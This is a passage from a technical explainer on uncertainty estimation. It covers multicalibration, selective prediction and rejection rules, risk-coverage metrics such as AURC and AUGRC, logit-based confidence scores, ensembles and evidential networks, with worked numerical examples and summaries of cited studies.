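where α is a small tolerance. The collection cannot include every conceivable group, because that would demand perfect predictions from limited data. It can include all sufficiently large groups that some simple computation identifies, such as every combination of four attributes. The team's algorithm repeatedly finds a group and score range where the predictions are off and adjusts them. They proved that this need not make the predictions less accurate, as measured by squared error.

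The running time of that algorithm grows with the number of groups, and someone has to list them. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version used at Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees that take these features and the model's current score as inputs and find the regions where the score is wrong. Correcting one region can introduce errors in another, so the procedure repeats until the log loss on held-out data stops improving.

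On 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut a measure of the worst subgroup error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, although isotonic regression was better on overall calibration. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models that already used Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, MCGrad lowered ECE for 86% of them but raised it by at least 7.6% in the worst-affected tenth. Most of the models sampled from those that got worse had faulty data specifications, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations.

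## Selective prediction, or answering some inputs and rejecting the rest

With a calibrated score, people know how often to expect an error, but they still have to decide which predictions to use. In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence score meets a threshold and otherwise rejects the input, leaving it to a person or another system.

A selective predictor has three parts: a predictor h that outputs a label, a function g that gives each input a confidence score, and a threshold τ. For an input x,

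output = h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and "reject" otherwise.

Changing τ changes which labels the user sees, but not the labels themselves.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and rejections cost. C. K. Chow worked out the relationship in research on character recognition that began in the 1950s. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for input x. If the model answers with that class, its expected cost is 1 − p(x). If it rejects, the cost is d. Answering is the cheaper option when 1 − p(x) < d, so the rule is to reject whenever

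p(x) < 1 − d.

The rule picks the cheaper option for every input separately, so no other rule has a lower average cost.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d = 0.2, the model should reject when the top class has a probability below 0.8. If a photograph has a true probability of 0.84 of showing a cat, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.16, which is less than 0.2. If the probability is only 0.70, the expected loss is 0.30, so rejecting is better. With three classes, the top probability is always at least 1/3, so the model should never reject when d is greater than 2/3.

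A high top probability isn't enough to justify an answer when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of d = 0.2. If a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for the label "no cancer" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "cancer". Both are greater than 0.2, so the model should reject, even though "no cancer" is 90% likely to be right.

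Chow's rule requires true probabilities, but a network's confidence scores are only estimates. In the earlier calibration example of 100 predictions, the model gave 50 predictions a confidence of 0.95 but got only 80% of them right. The other 50 had confidences of 0.75 or 0.55. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.1, the rule's threshold is 0.9, and a developer who trusts the scores will accept the 50 most confident predictions. The 10 errors among them add up to a loss of 10 and the 50 rejections to a loss of 5, for a total of 15, compared with 10 for rejecting all 100 inputs.

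An operator who can't quantify how bad a rejection is can instead choose the threshold on held-out data, for example the one that accepts 80% of inputs. The accepted set then depends only on the order of the scores, so miscalibration does no harm unless it changes that order.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted:

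selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / all accepted predictions.

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. For example, suppose a model labels ten photographs and gets eight right, and its two mistakes rank fifth and sixth when the predictions are ordered from most to least confident. At 40% coverage the selective risk is zero. At 60% coverage the model has accepted six predictions, including both mistakes, so the risk is 33%. At full coverage it is 20%. Rejecting the four least confident predictions gives a higher selective risk than rejecting none, because all four were correct.

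The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. In the example, it is the average of the selective risks after accepting one photograph, two, and so on up to ten, which comes to 0.149. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the order of its scores. To isolate the order, researchers often use the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect order, where all mistakes come last. In the example, putting both mistakes last gives an AURC of 0.031, so the excess AURC is 0.118.

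The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Several researchers have pointed this out, including Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance …*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers. A short calculation confirms it. If the scores are random and the test set is large, the excess AURC is −acc × ln(acc), where acc is the model's accuracy. This gives 0.18 at an accuracy of 0.80 but only 0.05 at 0.95, although the scores are equally useless in both cases.

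### The weight of one confident mistake

A more serious flaw of AURC is that a few mistakes among the most confident predictions can dominate the average. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls slowly as correct predictions are added. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

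*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each mistake in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Let G be the share of inputs whose scores are no higher than that of the mistake. On a large test set, AURC is the average loss with each mistake weighted by −ln(1 − G). A mistake at the 50th percentile has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th has 4.6, and one at the 99.9th has 6.9, and the weight grows without limit as G approaches 1. Zhou and colleagues still consider AURC useful and fine-tune networks to minimize it.

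Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk. They replace it with generalized risk, which divides by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones:

generalized risk = wrong accepted predictions / all inputs.

The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. It equals the share of all inputs that are accepted but predicted wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage. Each mistake now has a weight of G, so moving it from the middle of the order to the top only doubles its weight.

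AUGRC also has a simple formula. Draw two inputs at random. AUGRC is the probability that the model is wrong on the first and gives it a higher score than the second. This can happen in two ways:

- The model is wrong on both inputs, with probability (1 − acc)². Either one is equally likely to have the higher score, so this case contributes (1 − acc)²/2.
- The model is wrong on the first and right on the second, with probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong one scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC, where AUROC compares correct predictions with wrong ones.

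Adding the two cases gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

For an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.9, the AUGRC is 0.1 × 0.16 + 0.04/2 = 0.036. This means that 3.6% of inputs are mistakes that the model accepts, averaged over all levels of coverage. Confidence scores that ranked every correct prediction above every mistake would give 0.020, and random scores would give 0.100. A developer can also use the formula to weigh accuracy against ranking. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.8 has almost the same AUGRC, 0.037.

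AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, but AURC does not always improve, as three versions of the ten-photograph example show. The AUGRC values here come from the formula.

| Positions of the mistakes, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
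| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The model in the last row has a better AURC than the one in the first row, even though it is less accurate and ranks its predictions less well. Its only advantage is that its most confident prediction is right.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real data. On CIFAR-10, a confidence score from DeepGamblers, a training method with a built-in option to abstain, came with higher accuracy and ordered predictions better than a rival score, but the rival had the better AURC. Only four of the DeepGamblers model's 446 mistakes caused the first peaks in its selective risk. The images it got wrong most confidently were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have measured errors in the dataset. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

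AUGRC is the better choice for comparing methods in general. It is less useful to an operator who already knows the threshold, because the selective risk at that threshold is the error rate users will face. An operator who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of inputs also has good reason to care about a mistake among the highest-confidence predictions. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant range of coverage in such cases.

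### How far a model falls short of a perfect order

Accuracy limits what any confidence score can achieve. A perfect order would put every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. The accepted predictions would then all be correct until coverage reached the model's accuracy, and after that the model could only add mistakes. The highest possible accuracy at coverage c is therefore

1 if c ≤ acc, and acc / c if c > acc.

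At 90% coverage, a model with an overall accuracy of 0.8 can reach an accuracy of at most 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 on the inputs it accepts. In the ten-photograph example, accepting nine photographs means accepting at least one of the two mistakes.

Rabanser and Papernot study the shortfall from this bound at each level of coverage. The area between the bound and the model's actual curve is the excess AURC. They prove that five sources of error together limit the shortfall:

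shortfall ≤ label noise + model capacity + ranking error + sampling error + shift and training error.

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because their labels are partly random.
- Model capacity is the extra error on the accepted inputs because the model falls short of that best classifier.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted predictions with an equal number of those most likely to be right.
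- Sampling error comes from testing on limited data. It shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so halving it takes four times as much data.
- The last term covers training that stops short of the best fit, and inputs that differ from the training data.

The 100 predictions from the calibration example can illustrate ranking error. Suppose 50 of them each have an 80% chance of being right, 30 have a 70% chance and 20 have a 55% chance. Overall accuracy is 72%, so the bound at 50% coverage is 100%. The best realistic choice is to accept the first 50, for an expected accuracy of 80%. Selecting with a poor score might mean accepting all 30 of the middle group and only 20 of the top group, for an expected accuracy of 74%, which is 26 points below the bound. A better score could recover 6 of those points. The other 20 would remain, because every prediction in the top group has the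 same probability of being right, so a score computed from these probabilities can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

The sum of the five terms is only an upper limit on the shortfall, and the terms overlap, since accepting the wrong inputs can also increase the label noise and the capacity error among those accepted. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to attribute the shortfall to any one of them. Their formula for model capacity also doesn't match its description, because in the two-class case it gives zero whenever the model outputs the label 1, even if that label is wrong. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to possible remedies than as an exact breakdown of the shortfall.

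Their experiments support most of the list. On artificial data, the shortfall grew when they added noise or used a simpler model. They also tested Gemma 3, a family of language models, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Going from 4 billion parameters to 12 billion raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the excess AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

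### Why recalibration rarely changes which inputs a model accepts

As the earlier results on temperature scaling suggest, better calibration need not improve selective prediction. A correction φ that is strictly increasing, meaning that it always gives a higher score a higher corrected score, leaves the order alone. In symbols,

g(x) ≥ τ exactly when φ(g(x)) ≥ φ(τ).

If the developer adjusts the threshold to keep the same coverage, the model accepts the same inputs as before. For example, if a threshold of 0.95 accepted half the inputs and the correction turns 0.95 into 0.80, a threshold of 0.80 now accepts the same half. The accepted set changes only if the developer keeps the old threshold or fixes one in advance by Chow's rule. Calibration helps in the second case because the rule compares the score with the actual penalty for rejecting an input.

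Isotonic regression and histogram binning create ties in confidence, and the model has no basis for choosing which of the tied inputs to answer. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against histogram binning for selective prediction. They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately, because other researchers found that it worsens the order of inputs by confidence. Earlier the same year, in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) had listed a form of binning and a method related to vector scaling among the ways to improve this order.

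Temperature scaling is more subtle. Dividing all logits by T keeps the order of the classes within one input, but it can change the order of confidence between inputs. Let Δ_j be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class j. The confidence in the top class is

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−Δ_j / T)).

With two classes there is only one gap. A larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so the order cannot change. With three or more classes it can:

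| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (1.9, 0, 0) | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The input with logits (1, 0, −10) has one class close behind its top class, while the other input has two classes somewhat further behind. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top class to the others, and the two classes together gain more than the one. The order of the two inputs by confidence reverses at a temperature of about 1.3, so a model that could accept only one of them would accept a different one after temperature scaling than before.

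Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because, as the table shows, a swap persists after the temperature passes such a point. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues described earlier is better evidence, since temperature scaling moved a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC by less than two points. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, and Rabanser and Papernot accept that small gains are possible.

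### Scores that do change the order

Rabanser compared four ways to score predictions on CIFAR-100: the plain MSP, the MSP after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training, and an ensemble that averages the outputs of five networks. Self-adaptive training revises the labels of uncertain examples during training and adds an "abstain" class. Each cell gives the excess AURC followed by the ECE.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
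|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086, 14.2% | 0.033, 5.2% | 0.031, 6.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085, 0.8% | 0.033, 4.5% | 0.032, 5.0% |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081, 11.6% | 0.028, 3.4% | 0.028, 4.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065, 1.9% | 0.026, 2.6% | 0.026, 3.0% |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but hardly changed its excess AURC. Self-adaptive training left that network badly calibrated but gave it a slightly lower excess AURC than temperature scaling did. The ensembles had the lowest excess AURC throughout.

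These figures don't prove that ensembles order their predictions better, because averaging several networks usually raises accuracy too, and excess AURC depends partly on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that ensembles help mainly by improving the predictions themselves. The large improvement from the small network to the ResNet-18 may also partly reflect higher accuracy. Reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside excess AURC would separate gains in accuracy from gains in ordering.

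In a second experiment, Rabanser and Papernot tested the order more directly by training a small extra network to predict, from a classifier's internal features, whether the classifier would be wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out information that could improve the order. On CIFAR-10, the extra network predicted errors only slightly better than any of the four methods. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a dataset of 196 car models, only the ensemble came close to it. A developer can run the same test on any classifier whose internal features are accessible, given labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

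### Rejection when the data shift

Selective prediction would be most valuable on unfamiliar or degraded inputs, where models make more mistakes. Rabanser tested it on CIFAR-10C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The excess AURC was 0.004 on clean images, 0.015 at the lowest severity, 0.046 at the middle and 0.106 at the highest.

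Rabanser also used Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than its training images. The excess AURC was already 0.081 on images from familiar hospitals, and it grew on images from the new one. He concludes that under shift, the inputs left after rejection are no longer reliably the easy ones, and that selective predictors need either a more robust score or a separate check for shift.

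Part of the increase may come from lower accuracy, because excess AURC tends to grow as accuracy falls from a high level, even if AUROC stays the same. These results alone therefore can't show how much the confidence ranking worsened. Whatever the cause, a threshold that gave an acceptable error rate on the original data may accept many more mistakes after a shift. Even statistical guarantees on the error rate among accepted predictions depend on assumptions about how new inputs relate to the held-out data.

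### Rejecting inputs whose confidence is unreliable

Ordinary selective prediction keeps the inputs that the model is most likely to label correctly, which are not always the ones where its output is most useful. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a model that estimates lung cancer risk from a scan. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the label "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing that the risk is 30% could change the patient's care. A predictor that answers only when the outcome is nearly certain would reject this patient and many others with whom a radiologist most needs help.

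Their alternative is to reject an input when the model's stated probability is unreliable, whether that probability is high or low. Let f(x) be the stated probability of cancer, Y the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none) and s(x) a selector that equals 1 for accepted inputs. The pair is selectively calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, s(X) = 1) = p, for every p that f gives to an accepted input.

Among accepted patients with a stated risk of 30%, 30% should develop cancer. Suppose a model gives this risk to 100 patients. Fifty had scans on a familiar machine, and 15 of them develop cancer. The other 50 had scans on a new machine, and 30 of them develop cancer. The true rate for the whole group is 45%, so the model is miscalibrated. If the selector rejects the scans from the new machine, the stated risk of 30% is correct for the remaining patients. A threshold on the stated risk cannot separate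 the two groups, because all 100 patients have the same value.

Fisch and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a separate network as the selector. The user sets a minimum coverage, which stops the selector from rejecting nearly everything. To prepare the selector for shifts, they altered the training data in many ways, such as with the image changes used for data augmentation, and trained it to reduce calibration error across the altered datasets. They tested it on kinds of alteration not used in training. Averaged over coverage levels, calibration error among accepted inputs was 18–25% lower than with standard selectors, such as those based on confidence. The team acknowledges that the selector may not generalize to a real shift that looks nothing like the simulated ones.

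Selective recalibration, a method from 2024, trains the selector together with a correction such as temperature scaling. Training them together can help because a simple correction often cannot fit all the data. For example, no single temperature can fix a model that is overconfident on one kind of scan and underconfident on another. If the selector rejects one kind, a single temperature may be enough for the other.

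Neither approach aims to lower the error rate. A selectively calibrated model may accept a prediction with a confidence of 0.55 and be wrong 45% of the time on such inputs. Such a model suits a doctor who weighs the probability against other evidence, but not an automated system that acts on the label alone.

Calibration can also expose a dishonest use of rejection. Rabanser and colleagues developed an attack called Mirage, in which a lender trains its model to report low confidence for a chosen group of applicants. The model still gives them the right labels, so its accuracy looks normal, but the low confidence sends them into a slow or demanding review. A reliability diagram will show this underconfidence if the model is right about these applicants far more often than its scores imply. To detect the attack, the researchers propose that an auditor measure calibration on a reference dataset,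 with a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the deployed model. This check can work only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group.

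## Signals from a model's outputs and from disagreement between models

Selective prediction depends on a score that ranks inputs usefully, and so far that score has usually been the MSP. A developer can compute other scores from the same logits with almost no extra computation. A developer who can run several models can also check whether they agree.

### Four scores from the same logits

Let z_k be the logit of class k and p_k its softmax probability. Four common scores are:

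- maximum softmax probability = max_k p_k
- predictive entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k
- maximum logit = max_k z_k
- energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

High entropy means low confidence, so testers reverse its sign before using it as a confidence score. The table applies all four to the classifier of cats, dogs and horses.

| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
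| (3, 1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 3 | 3.17 |
| (6, 4, 3) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 6 | 6.17 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 3 | 3.72 |

The second row adds 3 to every logit. The softmax cancels this shift, so the MSP and the entropy stay the same, while the maximum logit and the energy score rise by 3. In the third row, the logit for "dog" has risen to match that for "cat". The MSP falls, the maximum logit stays the same, and the energy score rises because it adds up the evidence for all classes. Unlike the MSP, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

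One identity links three of the scores:

log(MSP) = maximum logit − energy score.

In the first row, this is 3 − 3.17 = −0.17, the logarithm of 0.84. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the identity to argue that the MSP loses information about unfamiliar inputs. They compared a familiar image with a photograph of a house number, which the classifier had not been trained to recognize. The two images had nearly the same MSP (1.0 and 0.99) but different energy scores (11.19 and 7.11). Ordinary training does not guarantee such a gap, because log loss does not change when the same amount is added to every logit. Researchers have observed that familiar inputs tend to have larger logits, but this may not hold for a particular network.

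The sign of the score can cause confusion. Physics-inspired papers define the free energy as E = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T), where the temperature T is usually 1. The score above is then −E, so unfamiliar inputs should have higher free energy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives this formula but describes unfamiliar inputs as having lower free energy, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' example.

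*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces the logit scores back to ODIN, arguing that ODIN's high temperature moved the softmax score back towards the logits. This is only partly right, because a softmax at any temperature discards a constant added to every logit. At a very high temperature, ranking inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP) amounts to ranking them by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. The paper also presents the energy score as an answer to overconfident logits. With few classes it can't help much, because the score always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, log K is about 2.3.

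None of these scores is best for every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. High logits for classes below the top one make an input look less in-distribution under the MSP and more so under the energy score, but don't affect the maximum logit. Which of these effects helps seems to depend on the architecture, so developers have to test the scores on their own network.

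### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the softmax of a very common type of network fails on extreme inputs. A ReLU network combines linear operations with the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The argument runs as follows:

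1. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the input αx stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, each logit follows a straight line as α grows. The line with the steepest upward slope eventually pulls away from the others, and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

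Suppose the cat logit is 0.2α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.1α + 3 in the outermost region. At α = 20 the two are equal. At α = 100 they are 21 and 13, and the two-class softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.9997, although the input lies far from every photograph in the training set.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes whose logits differ only by a constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the gap between logits by a fixed number, and the gap grows without limit. With T = 2, the confidence in the example is 0.98 at α = 100 but 0.9999 at α = 200. Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't help either, since inputs far along the direction have high confidence. The maximum logit and the energy score are also unsafe. Because the logits follow straight lines far along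 the chosen direction, both scores grow without limit whenever at least one logit rises.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, which provide most of the evidence in this field, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. It applies to inputs without fixed bounds, and it shows that high confidence on strange inputs can result from a network's construction as well as from poor training.

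In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training example. When the input is far from every training example, all the terms are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to guarantee such low confidence far from the training data in ordinary neural networks. In practice, they added noise images to the training data and penalized high confidence on them. Networks trained on the noise images alone were still highly confident on slightly altered versions, so at each training step Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for the image with the highest confidence and trained on that one. This lowered confidence on noise and on several unrelated image collections, with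 a similar error rate on the original task.

### Ensembles, dropout and training checkpoints

One network's output doesn't reveal whether an equally good network would have given the same answer. A deep ensemble tests this directly. The developer trains M copies of a network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, then averages their probabilities:

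p(y | x) = (1/M) × [p_1(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)].

Ideally, an ensemble's members agree close to the training data, where the examples constrain them all, and diverge farther away. Training and prediction with M members both take about M times as much computation as with a single model. Hofman and colleagues used ten members in their *probly* benchmark. On ImageNet, a single model took about 3 hours to train and an ensemble about 25. On CIFAR-10, the times were 30 minutes and 5 hours.

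Monte Carlo dropout saves training time because it needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training. Developers normally switch it off afterwards, but for this method they leave it on, run the same input many times with different values set to zero, and average the outputs. Hofman and colleagues set each value to zero with a probability of 0.5 and ran 100 passes per input, so each prediction took about 100 times as much computation as a single pass.

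Developers can also measure disagreement within a single training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages of training, and running each new input through all of them. They can average the checkpoints' probabilities, as in an ensemble, or count how many checkpoints give a label different from the final network's, with more weight on the later ones. With 20 checkpoints, a photograph's label deserves more trust if it has been "cat" since the fifth than if it was still switching between "cat" and "dog" at the nineteenth. This requires one training run, storage for 20 copies and 20 passes per input. However, checkpoints share a starting point and most of their training history, so they may repeat the same mistake where independently trained networks would differ.

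Full ensembles become less practical as models grow. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) start from one pretrained model and decompose each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. All members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths, starting from the pretrained values with random changes of about 1%. For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, sixteen members add about 0.2% more parameters, not counting each member's own output layer. The paper reports results comparable to those of an ordinary ensemble. The method mainly saves storage, because each input must still pass through every member.

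### Ambiguity and disagreement

Averaging the outputs hides the disagreement that the extra models were meant to reveal. The entropy decomposition from earlier recovers it as the total uncertainty minus the members' average entropy. With p_mk for the probability that member m gives class k, and q_k for the average over members, the disagreement is

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / q_k).

The table adds a middle case to the two extremes from earlier. All three pairs of members have the same average of (0.5, 0.5).

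| Members' outputs | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, each member's term in the formula is 1 × log(1/0.5) = 0.693, so the disagreement equals the total. In the last row, neither member differs from the average, so every term is zero. In the middle row, the members lean in opposite directions but neither is certain, and just over half of the total is disagreement.

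Hofman and colleagues also measured the two parts with a zero-one version, which replaces entropy with one minus the largest probability. Its disagreement term is zero whenever all members choose the same label, however much their probabilities differ. The choice of measure made little difference for selective prediction but a large difference for OOD detection. With Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, replacing entropy with the zero-one version cut the AUROC against CIFAR-100 images from 83.8% to 60.8%, so a low AUROC may reflect the formula more than the models.

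The disagreement is also a single number that doesn't identify the classes in dispute. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it approximately among the classes. Class k receives

C_k = variance of p_k across the models / (2 × average of p_k).

Dividing by the average matters for rare classes, whose probabilities are always small and so cannot vary much in absolute terms. A test of this approach used 39,970 photographs of the retina, grouped into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of which require treatment. Each image was run 30 times through a Bayesian network, and the most doubtful cases were referred to a doctor. The risk measure counted patients who needed treatment but received a safe grade and were not referred. A score based on C_k for the serious grades lowered this risk by 34.7%, averaged over coverage levels, compared with the total disagreement.

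The approximation is least accurate when the members disagree most. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class contributes 0.16, and the sum of 0.32 is close to the true value of 0.368. If they predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 0.50, but the true value is 0.693. Toure and Stephens propose a warning based on how skewed the probabilities are, but it would miss this case because two opposite and equally extreme outputs have no skew.

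### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to separate ambiguity from ignorance in one pass. Instead of a single set of class probabilities, they predict a distribution over possible sets, usually a Dirichlet distribution. This has one positive number α_k per class, which works like a count of evidence. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's, and a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is

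K / (α_1 + … + α_K).

For the classes cat and dog, α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both predict 50% each. In the first case, the vacuity is 1 because the network has almost no evidence. In the second, it is 0.02 because the network has much evidence that the photograph is ambiguous. Malinin and Gales's prior networks, an early version, were trained on unfamiliar examples to output low evidence for them. Many later versions are trained only on ordinary data.

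Each training photograph has one label, which can be used to judge the predicted probabilities but not the evidence count. If training scores only those probabilities, (1, 1) and (50, 50) do equally well, and the network learns one or the other by chance. Another kind of loss averages the penalty over the whole distribution, but one of its best solutions is a distribution concentrated on a single point, with no epistemic uncertainty. Developers therefore add a term that rewards spread and choose its weight, λ.

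Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, estimated how much uncertainty an evidential network should report. They drew 100 training sets of the same size from an artificial two-class problem, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential network's reported uncertainty did not match this variation with 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples, and the mismatch was especially large where there were no data. Changing λ over several orders of magnitude didn't fix it. Jürgens and colleagues call the added term an "uncertainty budget" because λ determines how much uncertainty the network may spread over the training examples.

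Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several popular versions learn with unlimited data. For an input whose true class probabilities are η, the target is

α = (1, …, 1) + η/λ.

With two classes and λ = 0.01, an evenly ambiguous photograph gets (51, 51) and a clearer one with η = (0.9, 0.1) gets (91, 11). Both sum to 102, so both have a vacuity of about 0.02, regardless of the size of the training set. In experiments on real data, the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

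An evidence total can still help detect unfamiliar inputs if it is lower on them. Shen and colleagues point out that the total is then nearly the same signal as the energy score. When the network computes each α_k as exp(z_k), the logarithm of the total is the energy score. They recommend training several models on different subsets of the data and teaching one evidential network to imitate the spread of their predictions. This did better than the standard evidential methods on both OOD detection and selective prediction, but it again requires training many models.

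Jürgens and colleagues accept that relative scores may be enough for OOD detection, which only needs unfamiliar inputs to rank below familiar ones. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models what people click on, defends evidential learning on similar grounds, as a heuristic that can work in practice if training stops early. DeVries and Taylor's confidence output often drifted to 1 for every input until they added a budget, set by hand, for the total penalty. With both methods, the order of the scores may be informative, but their size depends partly on the developer's settings.

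### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared these approaches by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with pretrained ImageNet weights using each method and averaging the results over three runs. For selective prediction, they rejected inputs in order of total uncertainty and computed the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the rejected share rises from zero towards one. For OOD detection, they used each method's epistemic uncertainty. The near-OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of objects outside the ImageNet classes, and the far-OOD images came from Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Higher is better in every column.

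| Method | Selective prediction | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Subensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

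At selective prediction, the ensemble takes ten times as much training as the single network and improves on it by only 0.008. Some of that gain may come from more accurate predicted labels rather than a better ranking of predictions by confidence. The ensemble leads by 0.041 at far-OOD detection, which is many times the variation between runs, but by only 0.006 on near-OOD images.

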